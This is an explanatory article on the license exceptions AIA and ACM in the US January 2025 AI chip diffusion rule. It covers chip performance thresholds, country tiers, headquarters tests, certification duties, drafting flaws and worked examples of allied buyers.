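# License exceptions for allied buyers and chip manufacturing in the January 2025 US AI diffusion rule

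## What are the two exceptions, and what does a reader need to know to follow them?

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on chips, issued two license exceptions, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) and Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM). AIA let exporters send advanced AI chips without a license to companies in 18 allied countries and territories, as long as the companies' headquarters and ultimate parents were also there or in the United States. ACM let exporters send such chips, also without a license, to private companies in most of the world for designing, making or storing chips, but not for running AI. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025)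 that it would not enforce the rule containing both exceptions. Gayed (2026) reports in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that BIS has since formally repealed the rule.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) is usually called the diffusion rule. Its central provision required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country. Training the most capable AI models takes large clusters of these chips, so a government that controls where the clusters are located has some control over who can train the models. Earlier US controls aimed to keep even small numbers of chips away from China and other countries of concern, while the diffusion rule focused on large numbers going everywhere else. BIS also cited public reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries outside the earlier controls to buy controlled chips.

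A worldwide license requirement alone would have required the same application process for a sale to a German carmaker as for a sale to an unknown reseller. BIS therefore added exceptions for shipments it considered low-risk, including AIA and ACM. BIS called the overall change for the 18 allies minimal. That seems fair for access to chips, but most shipments to these buyers had needed no license before 2025, so AIA mostly let them keep buying without a license, now under conditions.

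### Three lawful ways to ship a chip

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items with both civilian and military uses. Under the EAR, a chip can lawfully leave the United States if no license is required, if a license exception applies, or if BIS has issued an individual license.

"No license required", or NLR, means that an item needs no license for a particular destination, buyer and use. The exporter classifies the item, checks the rules and ships without seeking approval. The rules cover more than the destination. BIS's *Part 740*, the chapter of the EAR on license exceptions, gives the example of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip package. This memory can go NLR to some countries that raise national-security or missile concerns, but only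 if the separate rules on forbidden users, forbidden uses and embargoes do not require a license.

A license exception is standing permission from BIS for anyone who meets stated conditions to ship without applying for a license that would otherwise be required. Usually no official reviews the deal beforehand. By using the exception, the exporter certifies that it has met every condition. It enters the exception's three-letter code in its export filing and keeps records that BIS can inspect later. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke an exception without notice, and it can order a shipment already on its way to turn back or unload at any port of call. Some general restrictions also apply regardless of what a particular exception permits. For instance, an exporter cannot use an exception if a party to the deal is on BIS's Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS has been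 unable to confirm.

To get an individual license, an exporter submits an application describing the goods and the parties, which BIS reviews with other departments. For advanced chips, the diffusion rule also required a purchase order or an equally firm contract showing the actual quantity, and licenses would generally last one year. BIS would apply a presumption of approval to companies in the allied group and a presumption of denial to China and other arms-embargoed destinations.

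Exporters could ship chips without applying for a license both under NLR and under a license exception, but the AIA exception required steps that NLR did not. An exporter using AIA to ship chips to an ally first had to obtain a signed, one-time certification from the buyer, and with each shipment it had to tell the buyer in writing that it was using the exception. For large volumes, it also had to send the certification to BIS before the first shipment.

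### Which movements the rules reach

The EAR covers reexports and in-country transfers as well as exports. Suppose a supplier sends a server from California to Japan, the Japanese buyer sells it to a firm in Norway, and the Norwegian firm passes it to another company in Oslo. The shipment to Japan is an export, the sale to Norway is a reexport, and the hand-over in Oslo is an in-country transfer. The worldwide license requirement applied to all three, so each needed a license or an exception, and AIA and ACM were available for all of them.

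The EAR can also apply to chips that never pass through the United States. Under what BIS calls the foreign direct product rule, they cover certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or tools, including many of the world's advanced chips. Until January 2025, the version of that rule for advanced computing depended partly on destination and covered chips bound for specified countries of concern. In the diffusion rule, BIS replaced the list of destinations with the word "worldwide". A chip made in Taiwan with US tools and shipped straight to Germany could therefore need US authorization, even though both places were on the allied list.

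This reach explains why manufacturing got its own exception. One company may design a chip, another fabricate it, a third package it and a fourth store it, often in different countries. Without the exception, the worldwide license requirement would have applied at each of those steps, before the chip reached anyone who planned to compute with it. BIS stated that ACM was meant to minimize the rule's impact on supply chains.

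### Which chips count as advanced

Every item on BIS's control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a code that determines which controls apply to it. The code for advanced AI chips is 3A090.a. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a February correction to the control list, sets out its two alternative thresholds. A chip falls under 3A090.a if it has either

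- a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more together with a performance density of 5.92 or more.

TPP is BIS's measure of computing power:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding a third, the step that dominates AI arithmetic. Manufacturers by convention count that step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. A reader can get the same result by multiplying the speed on the data sheet, in trillions of operations per second (teraflops, for the usual kind of arithmetic), by the number of bits in each input. BIS gives the example of a chip running at 300 teraflops on 16-bit numbers. That is 150 MacTOPS, and 2 × 150 × 16 is 4,800. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has the same result.

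Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022, has a 16-bit speed of about 989 teraflops, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,800, more than three times the threshold. Nvidia's newer B200 has a 16-bit speed of roughly 2,250 teraflops, so its TPP is about 36,000, or seven and a half times the threshold.

Some chips can skip zeros in the data, a feature known as sparsity, and brochures often quote the higher speed this allows. BIS counts only the speed on "dense" data, where no zeros are skipped. Using the H100's advertised speed with sparsity would give about twice the correct TPP. Many chips also work at several bit lengths, and BIS counts the highest resulting TPP. For the H100, the choice of bit length makes little difference, because halving it roughly doubles the speed.

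Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of its logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the processing. Only dies made with modern, non-planar transistors count. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 reaches the 5.92 threshold if those dies cover no more than about 270 square millimeters. At a TPP of 4,000, the limit is about 676. Without this second threshold, a designer could keep each chip just under 4,800, and customers could make up the difference by buying more chips. BIS does not apply the density test to chips with a TPP below 4,800 that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centers.

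ECCN 4A090.a extends the control to computers, boards and components containing a 3A090.a chip. Several entries ending in ".z" extend it to products that meet the thresholds but were already classified for another reason, such as encryption. "Advanced chips" below means all of these. Somewhat weaker chips, classified under 3A090.b, were not subject to the worldwide license requirement and needed a license only for certain countries of concern. ACM covered these weaker chips as well, but AIA did not.

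Each chip has a single TPP figure, so BIS could also add up TPP across a shipment, a buyer or a whole country. The diffusion rule set its quantity limits this way. A TPP limit allows fewer chips as they get faster. For example, a limit of about 15.8 million TPP allows a thousand H100s or about 440 B200s.

### Countries and headquarters

The EAR sort countries into Country Groups, and a country can belong to several. Groups A:5 and A:6 contain favored partners. D:1 contains countries that raise national-security concerns, D:4 those that raise missile-technology concerns, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that D:5 includes China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. Macau is not in D:5, which is why chip rules repeatedly use the phrase "Macau or Country Group D:5".

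BIS can define where a control applies by including some country groups and excluding others. In October 2023, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, it applied its chip controls to destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. Israel is in D:4 because of missile technology, but it is also in A:6, so it was excluded from the license requirement.

BIS drew up a new list of countries for AIA instead of using the EAR's existing country groups. Poland was not on the list even though it is in A:5, the more favored of the two partner groups, while Taiwan was on it despite being only in A:6. A country's standing elsewhere in the EAR is therefore a poor guide to whether AIA was open to its companies.

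A company in a restricted country could easily get around a rule based only on destination by having chips delivered to a subsidiary elsewhere. BIS therefore uses a headquarters test, which considers where the buyer and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, are headquartered, in addition to the destination. The 2023 controls already contained a version aimed at companies from Macau and the D:5 countries. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that selling advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China requires a license, wherever the subsidiary is located.

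Both exceptions depended on where the buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent were located, but they allowed different countries. AIA required both to be in the United States or the allied group. ACM required only that both be outside Macau and the D:5 countries. A company in France with an Indian parent would have met ACM's location requirement but not AIA's.

### The three tiers

Commentators usually describe the diffusion rule as having three tiers. Tier 1 was the United States plus the AIA list: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Qualifying companies there could receive advanced chips under AIA in any quantity. BIS kept its existing strict controls on the third tier, Macau and the D:5 countries. Buyers everywhere else, in the middle tier,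 could receive small amounts under a separate exception, apply for licenses up to a country cap, or seek approval as trusted data-center operators with larger allowances of their own. The cap was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s or 22,000 B200s. BIS could raise it to as much as double that amount for a government that gave satisfactory security assurances.

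## Did shipments to allies need licenses before January 2025?

Most shipments of advanced chips to allies did not need a license. Between October 2022 and January 2025, BIS required licenses for these chips only where it saw a risk in the destination or in the buyer's ownership, and none of the 18 places on the later AIA list was a restricted destination. A supplier could sell any number of H100s to a German carmaker or a Japanese university without a license or a license exception. Older controls did require an exception for some computers and encryption products containing the chips. Allied companies also needed individual licenses for some shipments to plants and data centers outside the allied countries.

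### How the list of restricted destinations grew

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) introduced its first controls on AI chips in October 2022 and applied them only to China. Exporters needed a license to send the chips, or computers containing them, to China, and companies in China needed one to transfer them within the country. BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. It decided case by case on applications to send chipmaking items to plants in China whose owners were headquartered in the United States or a country in Group A:5 or A:6. For these, it considered the level of technology, the plant's customers and its compliance plans.

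A buyer in Dubai or Hanoi needed no license under these first controls. In rules that took effect on 17 November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) extended the license requirement to countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. Shipments to Vietnam (in D:1) and the United Arab Emirates (in D:4) now needed licenses. BIS also required licenses for shipments to companies that were headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose parent company was, even if they operated elsewhere. It gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating abroad. A data center in Frankfurt with a Chinese parent company therefore needed a license for its chips, while a German-owned one in the same city did not.

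The rules set out how BIS would review applications:

- For destinations in D:1 or D:4, BIS presumed approval, unless the destination was also in D:5 or was Macau, or the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in one of those places.
- For Macau and the D:5 countries, BIS presumed denial, whoever owned the recipient.
- For companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, BIS presumed denial wherever they operated. In corrections issued in April 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security specified case-by-case review for these companies when the chips were less sensitive ones.

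The April 2024 text also contained a presumption of approval for end users headquartered in the United States or an A:5 or A:6 country, unless a company from Macau or a D:5 country held a majority stake in them. This presumption was in a section on sensitive end uses, including chipmaking in China. Under that section, these companies did not need a license to receive AI chips in their home countries.

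Before 2025, the license requirement covered destinations that BIS considered risky, those in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Allies were outside these groups, but so were many other countries. Companies in Malaysia and Brazil could buy advanced chips on the same terms as German companies, so the chip controls gave allies no special status. The diffusion rule made a license the default everywhere, and a country's place on the allied list began to matter.

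### Computers and encryption products

Some products containing advanced chips were already controlled for other reasons. For example, national-security controls that predated the AI chip controls required exporters to get authorization to send certain high-performance computers (ECCN 4A003) anywhere except Canada.

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved products of this kind that met the AI chip thresholds into the new ".z" entries and mistakenly dropped the older controls on them. BIS explained when it corrected the error that a 4A003 computer with an advanced chip had needed a license only for the D-group destinations. For about four and a half months, exporters could send such a computer to Germany without a license, although the same computer without the AI chip required one.

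BIS restored the older controls on 4 April 2024 and kept the license exceptions that exporters had previously used for allied destinations. One of these, Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), already required the exporter to obtain a written statement from the buyer. Many encryption products similarly required a license for every country except Canada, but an exception covered most shipments. Some finished servers sold to allies were therefore subject to a license requirement but shipped under an exception, so the exporter did not have to apply for an individual license. For these servers, the diffusion rule replaced one set of paperwork with another.

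### Friendly shipments that did need permission

The 2023 requirement depended on the destination, so it also applied to companies BIS had no reason to distrust. An American cloud company needed a license to equip its own data center in the United Arab Emirates. A chip designer needed a license to have its chips mounted on boards in Vietnam, even if every board was going to a customer in Germany.

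BIS allowed some shipments without individual license applications. From April 2024, the Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) exception let exporters send D:1 and D:4 destinations weaker chips, as well as powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as those in top-end gaming cards. In October 2024, BIS began approving individual data centers in advance in countries where chip shipments required licenses, except the D:5 countries. An approved center could receive chips without a separate license for each order.

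For manufacturing, BIS issued a temporary general license in October 2023. A general license works much like an exception, in that anyone who meets its published terms can use it without applying. A version from 2022 had allowed limited manufacturing in China of items for use elsewhere. The new one applied in all the restricted destinations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security presented it as a way to limit the effect of the controls on supply chains. Its main terms were:

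- The recipient could be in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country, but neither its headquarters nor its ultimate parent's could be in Macau or a D:5 country.
- The recipient could integrate, mount, inspect, test, check and distribute the items. The list did not include designing chips or fabricating them.
- The finished items had to be for use outside the restricted destinations, by companies without headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.
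- Nobody could use it to develop or produce items at the direction of a company from Macau or a D:5 country, or in deals involving companies on BIS's blacklist, the Entity List.

A Taiwanese-owned plant in Vietnam or China could use this license to mount H100s on boards and send them to Germany. It could not use the license for boards going to a customer in Dubai, because the United Arab Emirates was a restricted destination.

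The license was open to more than US and allied companies. The regulation excluded only companies from Macau and the D:5 countries, so a Vietnamese-owned assembler in Vietnam qualified. BIS's introduction to the rule would have excluded that assembler, because it described recipients as companies headquartered outside all the restricted D-group destinations, but only the regulation is binding. BIS set the license to expire on 31 December 2025, almost a year after it published the diffusion rule.

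### What the diffusion rule changed

The worldwide license requirement covered the advanced chips and related software and technology. The weaker chips in 3A090.b still needed a license only for destinations on the 2023 list.

Extending the foreign direct product rule worldwide affected allies more than the wording might suggest. Before the change, a direct sale from Taiwan to a German-owned company in Germany could be outside US export law. This route mattered because Taiwanese factories make most of the leading AI chips.

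Two older license exceptions became unavailable for some products. The first, GBS, lets exporters send items to Country Group B, a long list of mostly friendly or neutral countries, if BIS controls those items there only for national-security reasons. BIS based the new worldwide license requirement on regional stability, a separate legal ground, so GBS no longer covered certain microwave components that also met the advanced-chip thresholds. The second, LVS, allows shipments below a set dollar value. BIS withdrew it for everything in entry 3A001.z because exporters could otherwise have sent small orders to Group B countries without the volume limits, certifications and reports required under the new exceptions. These changes had little effect on a typical allied buyer, since ordinary AI chips and boards fall under different entries, 3A090 and 4A090.

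BIS extended ACA for chips not designed or marketed for data centers to the whole world except Macau, the D:5 countries and companies based there. Otherwise, the worldwide license requirement would have covered even gaming cards shipped to shops in Germany. Sellers could use ACA instead of getting a license, but they had previously needed no exception for these shipments, and ACA required a written purchase order.

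### Why BIS included its allies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required licenses worldwide, though it could have required them for the middle tier and not for allied buyers. It gave two main reasons. A worldwide requirement would let the government see where advanced chips were, who had them and how they were being used, and it would let BIS attach conditions to shipments it was willing to allow. BIS argued that some risk of theft or diversion remained even when a trusted company in an allied country with strong export controls received the chips.

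The first reason is the weaker one for allies. Since November 2023, US rules had required exporters to identify ".z" products in their electronic filings for shipments leaving the United States and to print the ECCN of any advanced chip on the commercial invoice. The government knew much less about chips that went directly from Taiwan to Europe or that changed hands abroad. AIA would have filled only part of that gap. Exporters had to send BIS the buyer's certification only if the buyer was receiving a cumulative 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. Smaller buyers signed the same certification, but the exporter kept it.

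BIS gained more from the power to set conditions. When a shipment needs no license, BIS cannot make its approval depend on promises from the buyer. Once a license is required, BIS can waive it in exchange for commitments, which under AIA concerned resale and renting out computing power. The requirement for allies makes most sense as a way to obtain those commitments, since BIS intended to let nearly all the shipments through.

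BIS's phrase "minimal changes" was accurate about supply for a company with all its operations and owners in allied countries, but it understated how much the legal basis of the trade had changed.

### No license required and a license exception compared

An honest mistake was riskier for an exporter under an exception. Before 2025, the headquarters test applied to a shipment to Germany if the exporter had "knowledge" that the chips were for a company from Macau or a D:5 country. Knowledge in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, and the Bureau of Industry and Security warned exporters not to blind themselves to the facts. But an exporter that had properly checked a German buyer and missed a well-hidden Chinese parent had a defense.

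AIA, by contrast, covered only buyers that actually passed its headquarters test, and its text made no allowance for a reasonable mistake about the parent company. An exporter that made such a mistake in good faith might have faced a smaller penalty, but it would still have shipped without a required license. Ownership is also hard to check. When BIS issued the 2023 rules, it asked the public whether companies could get the information to work out where a foreign party was headquartered.

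The two kinds of permission also carried different conditions. A shipment that needed no license was still subject to the bans on certain users and uses, and the German buyer of a US-made chip still needed a license to resell it to China. But the exporter could ship without any promises or paperwork from the buyer. Under AIA, the exporter would have had no authorization without the required certification, even if the buyer was entirely suitable.

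On paper, BIS can also withdraw a license exception more easily than "no license required" status, because it can suspend an exception without notice. To end "no license required" status for a whole class of shipments, BIS has to amend the license requirement, although it can require a license for particular sales by writing to an individual exporter.

The difference between needing no license and using a license exception is smaller in practice, as the diffusion rule showed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended no-license status for advanced chips everywhere in a single rule. It didn't have to publish a proposal for comment first, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from that step. BIS chose to give companies about four months to comply. Goods already on their way to port on 15 May 2025 could continue under their old status, whether that was no-license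 or a license exception, as long as they arrived by 16 June. Allied buyers had needed no license because BIS had chosen not to require one, and they had little procedural protection if it changed its mind.

### Six destinations before and after

The table shows how the rules treated finished data-center chips for a private local buyer whose headquarters and ultimate parent are in the same place. The last column gives the diffusion rule as written. The Low Processing Performance (LPP) exception for small orders allowed each buyer 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, and the chips had to come directly from the exporter, not through a distributor.

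| Destination | Relevant Country Groups | From November 2023 | Under the diffusion rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | A:5 | No license required | AIA, in any quantity |
| Taiwan | A:6 | No license required | AIA, in any quantity |
| Poland | A:5 | No license required | LPP for small orders; otherwise a license, with approval presumed up to the country cap and denial after it |
| India | A:5 | No license required | Same as Poland |
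| Vietnam | D:1 | License required, with approval presumed and no cap | Same as Poland |
| China | D:1, D:4, D:5 | License required, with denial presumed | License required, with denial presumed |

Poland and India lost the most. Before the rule, their companies could buy chips as freely as German ones, without limit or paperwork. The rule put Polish and Indian companies under the country cap. Vietnam's companies already needed licenses. The rule gave them an exception for small orders and applied the same cap to them.

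Vietnam's entry involves a drafting conflict between two sections of the EAR. One made LPP available for every country except Macau and those in Group D:5, so it covered Vietnam. The other lists the only exceptions that exporters may use for advanced chips going to D:1 countries, including Vietnam, and the version that BIS published with the diffusion rule did not include LPP. BIS's introduction to the rule leaves little doubt that it meant LPP to be available for Vietnam.

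### Was case-by-case licensing replaced?

AIA replaced hardly any individual licenses, contrary to the common description. It covered chips going to companies in 18 places where the chips had needed no license or, in the case of certain servers, had shipped under older exceptions. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expected the diffusion rule to increase submissions by 800. That figure covers the whole rule, not just allied trade, but a rule that freed allies from many license applications should have reduced submissions.

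The description fits ACM better, though only in some countries. Before 2025, a company generally needed a license to send advanced chip technology to a design team in Vietnam, because the temporary general license did not cover design. It also generally needed one to send the technology to a plant there that assembled boards for customers in Dubai. ACM would have allowed both without an application. Even for these cases, "case-by-case" is imprecise, because BIS had presumed approval for such applications. In Malaysia or India, where manufacturers had needed no license, ACM only preserved access that the worldwide requirement would otherwise have ended. ACM did not cover plants in China, so a foreign-owned assembler there still depended on the temporary general license until the end of 2025.

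The diffusion rule introduced individual licensing for some buyers in allied countries that had not needed it before. Until 2025, for example, a German subsidiary of an Indian company could buy H100s as freely as its German competitors. Under the new rule, its parent's location disqualified it from AIA, so for anything beyond a small order it would have had to apply for a license or seek approval as a trusted data-center operator. It was unclear how BIS would have reviewed the license application, because BIS presumed approval for shipments to Germany but applied the country caps to companies with a parent outside the allied group.

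## Who could receive chips under AIA, and what did each party have to do?

AIA was for recipients in the 18 allied countries and territories of Tier 1. Twelve are in Europe, and the others are Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it chose places where the government had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and where conditions would encourage companies to use advanced AI to further the shared security and foreign-policy interests of the United States and its allies. The regulation's list also includes the United States, which mattered mainly for recipients owned by American companies. An American cloud company could equip its data center in Dublin under AIA because its home country was on the list.

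BIS did not explain how it applied its two grounds to particular countries. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Greece, Portugal, Poland and the three Baltic states are missing from the list, although all are in NATO. CSIS infers that the United States also wanted partners whose export controls and enforcement resembled its own. It calls this an unofficial filter, but it is close to the first ground that BIS gave publicly.

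### Location and headquarters

*License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, in the US government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets out AIA's conditions. The recipient had to be located in a Tier 1 destination, and both it and its ultimate parent had to be headquartered in one. The destinations could differ, so a Japanese group's subsidiary in Spain qualified.

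The text does not mention minority shareholders or companies between the recipient and its ultimate parent. The Japanese group's Spanish subsidiary would still have passed if the group owned it through a holding company in Singapore. The text also does not define "headquartered", which could have made eligibility unclear for a group with its registered office in Amsterdam and its top management in Singapore.

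AIA applied to "entities" of any kind, so a government laboratory in France could have received chips under it. ACM was limited to private-sector users.

### From classification to export filing

A Texas server maker selling AI servers to a German carmaker would first have had to classify them. AIA covered advanced chips, the boards and servers containing them, and much of the related software and technology. It did not cover ECCN 3E001, the entry for the technology used to develop and produce the chips, even though the worldwide license requirement applied to that technology. A company sending chip-production know-how to an allied factory would have looked to ACM instead. For some products, including the chips themselves, the exporter also had to check that BIS had approved or authorized the chip designer, a condition BIS added on 16 January 2025.

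The server maker next has to identify the "ultimate consignee", which AIA defined as the entity that owns the chips. The owner is not always obvious in a data center. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) noted that one company may own the building, another the servers, and others may handle physical or network security. If the carmaker keeps its servers in a rented hall, the carmaker, not its landlord, is the ultimate consignee. Only the owner had to sign anything under AIA, whereas BIS's separate program of validated data centers required both the owner and the operator of the chips to hold an authorization when they were different companies.

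The server maker then gives the carmaker the ECCN of each item. It has to do this only once per item, as long as the code stays accurate. The carmaker will need the code if it resells the servers abroad.

Before the first shipment of hardware, the server maker must also have the carmaker's signed certification. In it, the carmaker

- names itself and acknowledges that items of a stated description and ECCN will arrive under AIA,
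- promises not to pass the items to users or uses that the EAR prohibit,
- accepts limits on resale and on renting out computing power, and
- gives the names, titles and signatures of the people signing for it, with the date.

Each ultimate consignee had to provide this certification once. But every exporter had to obtain one, so the wording leaves some doubt about whether a single certification was enough for a carmaker with two suppliers. The safe course was to give one to each supplier. It would also have been sensible to list every type of product the carmaker might order, since the certification had to describe the items.

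The buyer did not have to state in the certification where it or its ultimate parent was headquartered. This omission is strange, since AIA was unavailable if either was headquartered outside the eligible countries. The exporter had to find this out for itself, and a buyer with a hidden parent could have signed the standard form without making a false statement about its ownership. A careful exporter would probably have added a question about ownership to its own paperwork.

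If the order was large enough, the server maker had to email the certification to BIS before the first shipment. It also had to notify the carmaker in writing, with every shipment, that the goods were being shipped under AIA. It could do this by email, but had to identify the shipment and specify which items AIA covered, or that it covered all of them. In its introduction to the rule, BIS said the notice should also include a statement about the certification, but the regulation did not require one.

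Finally, the server maker had to enter code C73 in the Automated Export System, the electronic system for shipments leaving the United States. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C73* (2025), a notice to companies that file in the system, lists the ECCNs and countries the system would accept with the code. An exporter that entered C73 for servers going to Poland would have received a "fatal error" and had to correct the filing. The system could catch a wrong destination, but none of the listed checks concerned the buyer's parent company. The checks would not have applied to a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Germany, because the shipment did not leave from the United States.

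Exporters could use AIA well before the diffusion rule's compliance date. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that the exceptions took effect on publication so that companies able to move quickly could benefit. The early start was of little use to allied buyers, because most of them needed neither a license nor an exception until the compliance date.

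### When BIS had to receive the certification

The reporting threshold was 253,000,000 TPP. At about 15,800 TPP per chip, that is about 16,000 H100s.

If the German carmaker ordered 10,000 H100s, or about 158 million TPP, the exporter would have to obtain the certification and keep it on file, but would not have to send it to BIS. An order for 20,000 H100s would total about 316 million TPP, so the exporter would also have to email the certification to BIS before shipping anything.

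As chips improved, smaller orders would have reached the threshold. A B200 counts for about 36,000 TPP, and CSIS's figures imply about 60,000 for a GB300, a newer Nvidia product. A buyer would have reached the threshold with about 7,000 B200s or 4,200 GB300s. The carmaker's order for 10,000 chips was well below the threshold with H100s but would have been well above it with B200s.

Even so, few buyers would have reached that threshold. CSIS estimates that 50,000 H100s cost roughly $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each, so 16,000 would cost about $400 million. BIS set much lower reporting thresholds for the middle tier. Under LPP, the exception for small orders, an exporter had to notify BIS before shipping 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, and had to send BIS the buyer's certification for shipments of any size.

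BIS would have learned little from the certifications it did receive. From a certification alone, it would have known that a named company was expecting a great deal of computing power. The form required the owner's name and a general description of the goods, but not the quantity, the delivery address or the name of the company that would operate the chips. The export filing would have supplied some of the missing information for chips shipped from the United States.

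### Faults in the drafting

The rule contradicted itself about who had to submit the certification to BIS. Paragraph (a) of AIA required the exporter to obtain and submit it before shipping any quantity of eligible hardware. Paragraph (c) required submission only for buyers receiving 253,000,000 TPP. If paragraph (a) governed, an exporter that shipped ten servers and obtained the certification but did not submit it would not have met the exception's terms.

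Paragraph (c) is probably the one to follow, because the threshold would have had no effect if exporters had to submit every certification. BIS's introduction also described the duty as applying to "certain large orders". An exporter that did not want to depend on this argument could have emailed every certification to BIS.

Two other mistakes were less serious. Paragraph (c) excused the parties from a second certification if the exporter gave the notice "described in (b)(4)", but there was no paragraph (b)(4). BIS must have meant (b)(3), which described the notice that goes with each shipment. The definition of ultimate consignee also contained a wrong or incomplete reference. It covered the owners of hardware and AI model weights (the learned numbers that make a trained model work) but not the owners of other software and technology, even though exporters had to give the ultimate consignee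 the ECCN for those as well.

The word "cumulative" was harder to apply because AIA did not specify over what period, or across which suppliers, an exporter should add up TPP. It also referred to a buyer receiving "a cumulative total processing performance (TPP) of 253,000,000" without adding "or more", though BIS is unlikely to have meant only that exact figure.

Consider a German cloud company that buys 6,000 H100s a year for three years. Each year's purchases come to about 95 million TPP, and the three years together to about 285 million. There are at least three ways to count them:

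- Per order or shipment, the company never reaches the threshold. The law firm Hogan Lovells seems to have read the rule this way, since it referred to the TPP "intended for the shipment".
- Per calendar year, it never reaches the threshold either. BIS defined "cumulative TPP" by calendar year for LPP, but only for that exception.
- As a running total with no end date, it crosses the threshold in the third year.

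Counting an order as a whole seems the most workable reading, though a buyer could then have stayed below the threshold by splitting its purchases. A running total is perhaps the most natural meaning of "cumulative", but it fits badly with the rest of paragraph (c), which required the exporter to submit the certification before the initial export. In this example, the initial export would have taken place two years before the company crossed the threshold, so the exporter could have met that deadline only by predicting the later orders. BIS's introduction also refers to large orders, which favors counting an order as a whole.

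Purchases from several suppliers raise a similar problem. If two suppliers each sell the company 10,000 H100s, the total exceeds the threshold although neither sale does, and the suppliers may not know about each other. For LPP, BIS addressed this by counting shipments from all exporters and requiring the buyer to certify that it was still within its limit. The AIA certification did not include such a statement.

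BIS amended AIA the day after publishing it to add the condition about chip designers, but did not correct these faults. They were still in the eCFR text in August 2026.

### A German company in Germany

The simplest case is a German carmaker with no foreign parent. It is located and headquartered in Germany, so its suppliers could have used AIA to supply any quantity of chips once the carmaker had signed the certification.

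Some of the carmaker's purchases might still have fallen outside the exception. It might have wanted chips from a designer that did not meet the January 2025 condition, or refused the limits on resale. The supplier would then have needed an individual license. For such applications, eCFR's *Regional stability* sets a presumption of approval, at section 742.6(b)(10)(iii)(A)(2), for shipments to Tier 1 destinations and to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in one.

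A presumption of approval means that BIS expects to grant the license unless it finds a reason to refuse. It is weaker than an exception because the supplier has to apply and wait. The supplier also had to state the total TPP of each product in its application, which AIA did not require. BIS can attach conditions to a license, so a carmaker that declined to sign the certification might have had to accept much the same terms to get a license.

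### A Singapore company's German data center

A cloud company headquartered in Singapore could not have used AIA to get chips for a data center near Frankfurt, because Singapore was not in Tier 1, although Germany was. This was true even if a German subsidiary owned the chips.

The company could have received small quantities under LPP. But for that exception, the regulation defined the ultimate consignee as the ultimate parent, so the whole group shared one allowance. Chips sent under LPP to the company's sites in Singapore or Malaysia would have reduced what it could send to Frankfurt.

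For more chips, it could have applied to become a National Validated End User, a status BIS created for trusted data-center operators. Each such company had its own allowance in each country, which rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 (about 40,000 H100s) to about 5.1 billion in 2027 (about 320,000). Otherwise its suppliers needed individual licenses, and two review policies seemed to apply to them:

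- Paragraph (A)(2) presumed approval for shipments to or within Tier 1 destinations. Germany is one.
- Paragraph (B) covered shipments to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent outside Tier 1. For them, BIS presumed approval only until the country cap was used up, and then followed a policy of denial. Singapore is outside Tier 1.

The two paragraphs did not conflict in practice while the cap had room, because BIS presumed approval under both. According to BIS's public information page, licensed chips count against the host country's allocation. The host here was Germany, a Tier 1 destination, and the rule set no cap for Tier 1. Counted that way, the Frankfurt data center could never have reached the point at which BIS would switch to denial.

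The heading of paragraph (B) also supports the Singapore company's case, because it refers to "all other destinations", which would exclude Germany. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, likewise starts with the presumption of approval for Tier 1 and then applies the caps to "all other exports". But BIS's introduction described the companies subject to the caps by the location of their headquarters and parent companies, and did not exempt their sites in allied countries. A presumption of approval seems the better reading, but a company planning a large data center would have wanted BIS to confirm it in writing.

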